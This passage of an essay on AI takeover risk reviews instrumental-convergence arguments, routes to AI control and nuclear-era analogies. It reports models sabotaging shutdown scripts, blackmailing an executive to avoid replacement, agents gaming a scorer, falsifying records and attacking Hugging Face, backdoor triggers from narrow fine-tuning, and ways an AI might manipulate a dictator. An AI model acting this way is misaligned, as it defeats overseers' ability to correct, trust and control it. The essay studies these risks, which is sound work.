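In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a result that at first seems to contradict the theorem. Gallow also imagined an AI with random desires, and found that they are equally likely to favour either of two acts if the AI has no choices left to make afterwards. In the robot example, if the roll of a die decides which room the robot gets, staying on is worth the average of the three rooms. That average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so staying on is best for only half of all preferences.

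The robot's preference for staying on therefore comes entirely from its freedom to choose a room later. Gallow accepts that random desires favour acts that leave more choices open. He also found biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards leaving less to chance, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these biases only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

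A critic objected in an online discussion that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that an agent may choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, making one decision instead of a series. He admitted he was not confident about what random desires would favour in the critic's example. The robot in that example has four plans, and three of them begin with staying switched on, so the critic is right about that case. But nobody knows how to count the plans open to a real AI, or how many of them begin with seizing power. Gallow invited critics to say how they would assign probabilities to an AI's possible desires, since whether those desires favour seeking control depends on that choice.

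Another objection is that instrumental rationality does not require an AI to protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue anything it wants. This may be right about an agent that changes its own mind, but it is less reassuring about an AI that expects engineers to retrain it tomorrow, because today the AI still has its old goal and can see that retraining would defeat that goal.

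The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a different step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He pointed out that showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, or that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity. He wrote that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The usefulness of power could lead an AI to a takeover only if the AI cared very little about what happens to people.

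Thorstad also showed how much the theorem depends on how outcomes are counted. He imagined replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a region full of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland offers the robot seven activities, there are ten outcomes in total, and Dreamland contains the best one for seven preferences out of ten. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But we cannot predict what a clever AI will do by counting states if it would see that Dreamland's activities are all much the same.

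The second answer is surely right, but it helps Thorstad less than he suggests. The count should include only differences that matter to the agent, and for most large projects, having money, computers and time matters a great deal. Even an easy fix would work only if developers used it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could lead to a race to the bottom on safety practices.

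The most important objection is that trained systems do not have random goals. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being shut down above all else. It will shut itself down, even though most shuffled versions of its values would have kept it running. Those versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

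Thorstad thinks modern language models are unlikely to go badly wrong in this way, because they learn about human morality from an enormous amount of text. He tested this with a scenario from Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this. The model's output was a refusal with sensible moral reasons.

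A model's ability to explain what is wrong with a plan is only weak evidence that it would not carry out the plan while working on a difficult task. Developers also reward AI agents for finishing long tasks, which an agent cannot do if someone stops it or if it lacks the resources. Goals that come from this kind of training may favour staying on and gaining access more than random goals would.

### Is the wish to dominate a product of evolution?

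The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reject an earlier step in the argument. They say that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because humans have both. Our ancestors competed for mates, food and rank, so they evolved ambition and aggression along with intelligence. They think engineers can build intelligence without those drives. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American.

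This is a good objection to films in which machines hate their makers, but it does not answer Omohundro, whose chess robot had no ambition or aggression. Russell's standard reply is that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it a simple objective with no safeguards. By then the disagreement had moved from evolution to whether developers can specify goals and safeguards well enough, which is the alignment problem.

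Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that fears of AI takeover rest partly on anthropomorphism, because they attribute goals, desires and a motive for self-preservation to machines that humans built. This criticism is fair when someone infers resentment or pride from a chatbot's tone. It has less force against the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which derives a tendency to avoid shutdown by counting outcomes, without assuming that the machine has feelings. But the theorem does assume that the machine consistently pursues some goal, and experiments would have to test whether a particular AI does so.

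Language models also complicate the evolutionary objection. Natural selection did not shape them, but they learn by predicting text written by creatures that did evolve. That text is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death, and it includes many stories about machines that rebel. A model could therefore act like a would-be tyrant without having evolved or needing power for any purpose. When a model resists its operators in a test, it may be seeking power, removing an obstacle to a narrow task or imitating something in its training text.

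### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. The shutdown depended on a small program that the models could edit. OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

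Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then studied the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model treated the mathematics problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. When they changed the instructions to prioritize allowing the shutdown, Gemini and two OpenAI models, including o3, stopped resisting.

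The models in this test were therefore removing an obstacle to a narrow task. A model that valued its own survival would not have accepted shutdown so readily once the instruction was clear. The result still supports part of Omohundro's argument, since a trivial goal was enough to make a model disable its off switch. But it also shows that developers can sometimes prevent this with a one-sentence instruction, at least when they have foreseen the conflict.

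Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The models almost never blackmailed the executive when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with the model's assigned goal.

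Blackmail could be a means to an end, because a model that has been replaced cannot pursue its assigned goal. But some models still used blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. Instrumental convergence does not explain this well, because the work would have continued without them. Imitation explains it better, since the scenario reads like the plot of a thriller, with a convenient secret and a deadline, and Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to stop the replacement.

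Another result from the study makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting for the testers. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove what the model believed, because a character in a story would also treat the story as real. Blackmail would harm its victim even if the model were playing a role. Whether it is playing a role matters more for a takeover, which would probably require many copies to follow a consistent plan for months. There is little reason to expect that from a system that is acting out whatever scene it is in.

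### Insecure code and wishes to enslave humanity

Imitation is also the most likely explanation for the most explicit wishes to dominate that researchers have recorded. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. None of the examples concerned power or the relationship between humans and machines. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions expressed harmful views, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a version of the study that Nature published in 2026, the rate reached about 50 percent for some models.

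In a further experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the cause was the assistant's apparent deception of the user, not the flawed code alone. In another experiment, the researchers added a trigger phrase to the examples with flawed code. The resulting model expressed harmful views only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

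In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in such models that grew stronger when a model gave misaligned answers. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on bad code seems to have taught the models to behave like the kind of character who would write it, and such characters also say cruel things about humanity. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse most of the effect.

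Wishing to enslave people does not help a model write insecure code, so this is not a case of instrumental convergence. It is also weak evidence of a lasting wish for power, since the models mostly answered questions and had nothing to gain. But the experiments do count against the hope that a model's knowledge of morality will keep its goals from going badly wrong, because GPT-4o understood morality well enough to satisfy Thorstad, yet a small amount of narrow training made it praise slavery.

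### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. No researcher had scripted the attack. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The fullest account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Its investigators had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

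The test mistakenly included problems that had no solution of the intended kind, so many of the agents had an impossible task. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they concluded from a published description of the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about how it worked.

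METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the general picture fits the messages, in which most of the agents' large projects were attempts to fool the scorer.

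The attack was therefore a means to a narrow task, and a pointless one. It resembles Omohundro's prediction that his chess robot would break into other machines to win more games. The agents also went beyond what the task needed. METR found that 66 of the 100 were more broadly interested in obtaining login details or shared computing infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Instrumental convergence implies that an agent should collect resources like these, which are useful for many purposes.

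Some agents risked their own survival by volunteering for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent that still had most of its computing budget hesitated, then reasoned that its chance of a good score was probably already gone and agreed to what it called a sacrifice. This would be hard for an animal with a survival instinct, but an agent that values survival only as a means has reason to give it up once it is no longer useful. It is harder to explain why agents helped one another, because much of this help did not benefit the helper's own task. They may have been imitating human teamwork or repeating behaviour that training had rewarded, but METR did not investigate the cause.

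Thorstad's test with GPT-4o looks less reassuring after this incident. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But this restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the records, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

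Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was struck by its scale, the cooperation and the agents' efforts to falsify records of their own actions. A reader commented that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since the agents could have just been trying very hard to complete their task.

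The reader is probably right about the motive, but Cotra could still be right about the danger. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer and seldom showed any interest in deceiving people. Cotra points out that they could easily have deceived people if they had needed to. If human supervisors had been the obstacle to a good score, the same motive would have given the agents a reason to deceive or disable them, even though none of the agents wanted to rule.

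## How an AI could gain control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a reason to disable anyone who could keep them from getting a good score, but they were far from ruling anyone. They had no soldiers or legal authority, and OpenAI could switch off the computers they ran on. Writers on AI takeover describe three ways a machine might gain unchecked control. It might gain such a large lead in capability that it could seize power before anyone responded. People might hand over so much work and so many decisions that they could not take them back. Or an AI might gain influence over an existing dictator.

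### Pulling ahead and striking first

Bostrom described the best-known version of a sudden seizure of control in *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, an AI that is good at AI research improves its own design, and the improved version finds further improvements faster. This *intelligence explosion* makes it far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion. It then behaves well while secretly gathering resources, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

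A single system would get that far ahead only if the explosion were short compared with the time gap between laboratories. Bostrom thought that an explosion lasting days would probably leave one winner, while one lasting many years would let rivals keep up. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, six months apart. If AI makes both ten times faster, they are still six months apart, but the leader is now ahead by five years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. A modest lead can therefore become decisive even if the follower works just as fast.

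MacAskill and Moorhouse think progress will probably become ten times faster once AI can replace human researchers, but that people and institutions would not speed up with it. If the last century had run ten times faster, they calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An AI that tried to take control during such a period might succeed before a parliament could meet.

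Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most confident case for this route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would win, even though nobody can predict how. Similarly, a beginner playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. A grandmaster with an extra queen can beat the best program, and humanity starts with all the factories, power stations and armies. The book's story accounts for this disadvantage, since its AI must secretly acquire computers and human helpers before it can do without people.

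### How far research has sped up

The first step on this route has begun. Drawing on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. At twice the earlier rate, Anthropic would make an extra year's worth of progress each year, and AI would account for nearly ten months of it.

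These numbers are less certain than they appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Redactions made for ordinary commercial reasons like this could prevent outsiders from measuring a decisive lead as it builds up.

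*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence that public models are rapidly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Faster research becomes an explosion only if research speed grows faster than the work required for each new improvement. Suppose AI does all the research, and each new version works 10 percent faster than the last. If each improvement takes 5 percent more work than the one before, it will take about 95 percent as long, and progress will keep accelerating. If each takes 20 percent more work, it will take about 109 percent as long, and progress will slow down.

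METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) inferred that full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, might be less than a year away. He rightly called this a naive extrapolation, since it projects a single year's trend whose size METR is unsure of. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

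### Turning a lead into control

A sudden seizure of power depends most heavily on the premise that an AI could turn a research lead into control over people before they reacted. Rendall and colleagues review several reasons for doubt. Even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production before they become weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead, since a rival who steals a model's parameters immediately has the same model. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 but did not use that lead to rule the world.

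A misaligned AI would also have to keep its preparations secret. Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from the agents' records, but only after it had happened. To stop a takeover, overseers would need to find and believe such records while the system was still preparing.

Human coup plotters also have to keep their plans secret, but they rarely need a technological lead. They usually take over an army and a treasury that already exist, and they succeed if enough officers expect them to succeed. The Bolsheviks captured the government in Petrograd almost overnight in 1917, then fought a civil war for several years to control the rest of Russia. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more like a foreign conqueror, who doesn't need the defenders' loyalty. An AI with a smaller lead would be in the plotters' position and would have to win people over or gain command of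 weapons that were already automated.

### Handing over the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gain control without a secret plan or a machine that seeks power. The process starts when AI does ordinary work better or more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human buyers and managers loses business to one that doesn't, and armies and ministries face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, and each AI may do exactly what its users ask.

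The argument rests on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, wages equal about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. States have also needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which sometimes gave rulers a reason to let them vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

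Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one spread by machines could survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to reproduce culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

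When people lose influence over one part of society to AI, they become more likely to lose it over others. For example, if AI replaced most office workers, a government that had relied on taxes from wages might come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, and ministers would listen to those companies. The companies could then ask for looser rules on automation and pay for advertising to make the rules popular. More people would lose their jobs, and strikes would no longer do much economic damage.

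The obvious remedies can make this worse. If the government pays everyone an allowance, nobody starves, but citizens now depend for money on a government that used to depend on them. If it restricts AI-made propaganda to protect elections, it gains more say over what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the task of protecting people passes to a government that is losing its own reasons to protect them.

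Under relative disempowerment, people could live comfortably and be richer than ever, but have little influence over an economy that mostly serves other purposes. Under absolute disempowerment, machines could outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs in a country that looks wealthy on paper.

The argument's weak point is its claim that institutions serve people only while they need those people's work. Pensioners do not work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil because its democratic institutions were already strong. Such institutions evidently can outlast the conditions that produced them. But people still staff Norway's courts, police and tax offices, and people still count pensioners' votes. No country has shown that the right to vote survives when the state can run without any of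 its voters' work.

People may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict. He also stresses that people react to what they expect. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank and make it fail, and fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements or bans long before machines had replaced everyone.

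Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the slide into AI control would be smooth, but it could still fail. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, Parliament sided with the owners and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar alliance between the state and owners, and argue that a country or firm that held out would lose ground to those that didn't. Resistance has its best chance early, while strikes still hurt, but at that stage automation may seem to be doing people more good than harm.

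It is also hard to know when to resist. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and says that leading AI companies' tests of dangerous capabilities typically address the sudden kind. Testing one model could hardly reveal the gradual kind, because every model might be working as intended.

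Some human tyrants rose just as undramatically. Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when his colleagues regarded the post as mainly administrative, and he used its control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. His rivals noticed too late how much power they had delegated, but it had all gone to one man, whom they could in principle have dismissed. In gradual disempowerment, power passes to different systems in thousands of offices, so there may be no single ruler to dismiss. The word "takeover" therefore fits this process poorly, unless one or more of those systems later use their position to keep people from reversing it.

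### Deceiving one person

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, suggests that an AI could gain power through a dictator. He describes a dictatorship as a centralised information network, in which all reports go to one place and all orders come from it, so whoever controls the person at the centre controls the state. In a democracy, courts, newspapers, companies and local governments make many decisions themselves and can correct a leader's mistakes.

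Harari says that powerful subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. In a passage of his book *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, he writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". The ruler would invite the AI into the palace, so it would not have to break out of a laboratory. All that is missing, Harari has said, is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

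An AI could gain power over a ruler by controlling what information reaches him, much as Sejanus did for a time under the Roman emperor Tiberius. After Tiberius left Rome for the island of Capri around AD 26, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, came to control access to him and much of his correspondence. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law had got a letter to him that exposed a plot. An AI that sorted all of a ruler's messages could intercept such a letter, or supply a convincing explanation before he read it.

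An AI that gained control by manipulating a dictator would need far less technology than one that seized power suddenly. It would have to be a trusted adviser and a skilled manipulator, but it would not need better weapons than everyone else, because the dictator already has an army. Research that Rendall and colleagues cite suggests that AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts. A dictator also has fewer people around him who dare to tell him he is being fooled.

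Still, persuading someone in an experiment is easier than steering a suspicious autocrat against his own interests for years. He might consult several AI systems from different makers, or keep human advisers who hate the AI. The AI would also gain only the dictator's own power. If his generals concluded that he was taking orders from an AI, they could remove him, as generals have removed many other dictators, unless he had already replaced them with machines. An AI that controlled one dictator would also control only one country, and foreign states could still oppose it.

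Democracies are safer only if their many decision-makers rely on different sources of advice. If a country's legislators, judges and journalists all consult the same model, an AI that shapes the model's answers can mislead them all at once, and their formal independence will not help much. Harari also warns that elected leaders sometimes refuse to give up power and keep elections as a façade. Such a leader would become a dictator, whom an AI could then control.

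Of the three routes, this one has the closest human precedents. The mayors of the palace, who managed the Frankish royal household, gradually took over the government while the Merovingian kings kept the throne. In 751 one of the mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian king and founded a new dynasty. Human usurpers often want the title as well as the power, and claiming the title reveals their takeover. An AI with no use for reputation could leave a figurehead on the throne indefinitely. As with the president and the garrison, people would see that the AI had taken control only if the ruler gave an order that it did not carry out.

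### Intelligence is not yet power

All three routes assume that a capable machine can obtain power, or that people will give it some. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, not simply because of their large brains. A brilliant program that cannot move money or operate equipment has very little power.

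Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to grant such access slowly, especially where mistakes could kill someone. A system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone trusted it with more important work. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment completely. A bank does not need to know that every clerk is honest if no clerk can transfer large sums alone. Engineers can similarly limit an AI's permissions, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

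The argument is strongest against scenarios in which an AI becomes highly capable and takes over the world almost overnight. It is weaker against an AI that behaves well during a trial period in order to gain more access. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals or power plants is also little guide to its adoption in AI laboratories, where an intelligence explosion would start, because laboratories can use a new model in their own research almost immediately.

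The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, so limits on access can fail even at a leading laboratory. But the agents still lacked nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor count as power.

This objection is weakest against gradual disempowerment. Organisations that grant access only as systems earn it will still grant a great deal to systems that perform well. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will remain in charge as supervisors. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that supervisors could follow such fast and complex work, and expect them to depend on other AI systems to understand it. The two sides disagree about whether someone who signs off on a machine's decisions can still refuse them, which will probably vary by workplace. A clerk who must approve a thousand files an hour cannot meaningfully refuse, unlike a doctor who has time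 to examine the patient.

### If machines gain power, must people lose it?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumed that AI systems would acquire a great deal of power and asked whether people would then lose theirs. The answer depends on the kind of power. *Power-to* is the ability to do things, and one party can gain it without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if one side uses it illegitimately, the other side loses power.

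Instrumental convergence is about power-to. It suggests that an AI would want money, energy and computers, but not that it would want people to rule. Bales therefore looked for reasons a machine with power-to would also seek power over people, and found two. People can do useful work for it, and they can threaten it.

Both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI cannot control people, and a very strong one may have little reason to govern them because it neither needs their labour nor fears their anger. AI rule over people might therefore be temporary. But an AI beyond the zone could still take the land and energy that people need to live, without trying to rule them, and it would have lost one reason to keep them alive.

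How much people would lose depends on the scope of the AI's goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one stock trade would not need vast resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more and might treat even a slight chance of human interference as worth removing. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such open-ended goals, and he finds the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

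He also doubts that force would be the best method. Countries often get what they want from their neighbours by trading, because war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk being shut down, so it might do better to hire them. Rendall and colleagues describe how this peace could break down. If people fear that an AI will soon be too strong to stop, they have a reason to shut it down now, and if the AI anticipates this, it has a reason to act first. Each side might attack even though both would prefer to cooperate.

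Bales imagines an arrangement in which AI systems control most of the galaxy while people keep most of Earth and live well there. People would have no say in the larger civilisation, a loss he calls disenfranchisement. Whether the machines had unchecked control over people would depend on why they left Earth alone. If people had weapons that could seriously damage them, the machines would face a real check. If the machines merely did not want to interfere, people would still be subject to domination, although their daily lives might look the same.

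### Many machines instead of one

Several powerful AI systems with different goals might keep any one of them from taking over. Bales points out that people could then ally with some systems against others, and that even a less capable AI on the human side would reduce an opposing system's advantage. Systems that cared about people might build safeguards against those that did not. States have often joined forces against an aspiring conqueror, and similar alliances are a serious obstacle to a sudden seizure of power by an AI.

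Divisions among AI systems protect people less if the systems are copies of one model, or if they can make reliable agreements with one another more easily than with people. Divisions also don't always protect the weaker party. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, especially the Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans made a reasonable alliance against the danger they knew, but they ended up under Spanish rule. People who relied on one AI to defeat another could make the same mistake.

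Bales's two hopes also conflict. Alliances require several advanced AI systems, but trade might protect people best when there is only one. Bales cites research by economists which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. Similarly, an AI that could trade with many other machines would lose less by fighting people.

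Competition between machines also drives the gradual route. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and the pressure grows with the number of capable rivals. Competition among evenly matched AI systems could prevent any of them from becoming a singleton and still leave people with very little influence, much as small countries have sometimes had little say in a balance of power among large ones. People could benefit from the rivalry only if they could switch between systems and judge for themselves which had served them better, and a country that had let its own administrators and engineers go would be unable to do either.

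## Nuclear weapons as a precedent

No AI has yet given anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so writers on the subject often reason from the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and it did not come to rule the world. Two other effects of the bomb also have parallels in the debate about AI. Governments considered giving up some of their power to a world authority, and American presidents became able to order the deaths of millions of people without anyone's consent.

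### The American monopoly

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Declassified US government figures show that the American stockpile was small for most of that time.

| Year | Bombs in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

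The country could have used even fewer bombs than it had. In 1947 all 13 were in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty bombers could carry them, all from a single air group in New Mexico. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman the figures that April and wrote in his diary that Truman looked grim.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. They concluded that the Soviet Union would not surrender and that its army could still overrun Western Europe. To control the Soviet Union afterwards, the United States would have needed millions of soldiers, but it had sent most of its soldiers home.

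The Americans also knew little about their rival. Their target maps relied heavily on photographs that the German air force had taken during the war. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably have one by the middle of 1953.

The American monopoly was not much use for making threats either. Communists took over Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing in February 1948, and in June Stalin closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not among the few that could carry atomic bombs. The United States flew food and coal into West Berlin for almost eleven months, until Stalin reopened the roads.

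### Calls for a preventive war

Albert Einstein expected governments to fight wars to keep such weapons from their rivals. Leaf quotes a December 1944 letter in which Einstein warned the physicist Niels Bohr that secret military research would "lead inevitably to preventative wars".

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led protests against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for using the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. He wanted the Western powers to offer the Soviet Union a place in an international authority over atomic energy and to threaten war if it refused. Russell thought Stalin would probably give in, but he accepted that there might be a war. He later denied having supported such a threat, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

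John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, was less patient. Life magazine reported after his death that he had said in 1950, of bombing the Soviet Union, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" The Soviet Union then had a few bombs and poor means of delivering them. Both men reasoned that war would become more dangerous as the American lead shrank.

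Truman disagreed. In 1948 he refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces, telling his advisers that a weapon that killed women and children on this scale was not an ordinary military weapon. In August 1950, when his navy secretary suggested in a speech that the country start a war to compel peace, the government disowned the speech, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

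It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from principle and how much from weakness. Weakness cannot explain all of it, because by 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 warheads, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed cities in Western Europe in return.

### Would the same limits hold back an AI?

A shortage of weapons would hold back an AI for less time than it did the United States. The United States had to build enormous plants to make the few kilograms of plutonium each bomb needed, whereas a developer can copy a trained model onto any suitable chips within minutes. But factories would still have to build any drones or missiles the model designed. An AI that had just pulled ahead might be in the same position as the United States in 1945, with a design nobody else had but very few weapons.

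Limited means of delivery would hinder some attacks more than others. An AI could reach foreign computers over the internet without any bombers, but it could not patrol a foreign city that way.

Uncertainty would be a greater obstacle than it was in the 1940s, because several states can now retaliate. A surprise attack that disabled 99 percent of a rival's 1,000 warheads would still leave ten, enough to destroy ten cities. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could do much better. States can keep their missile-control computers off any outside network. Swarms of tiny drones might block the launchers, but they would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could survive.

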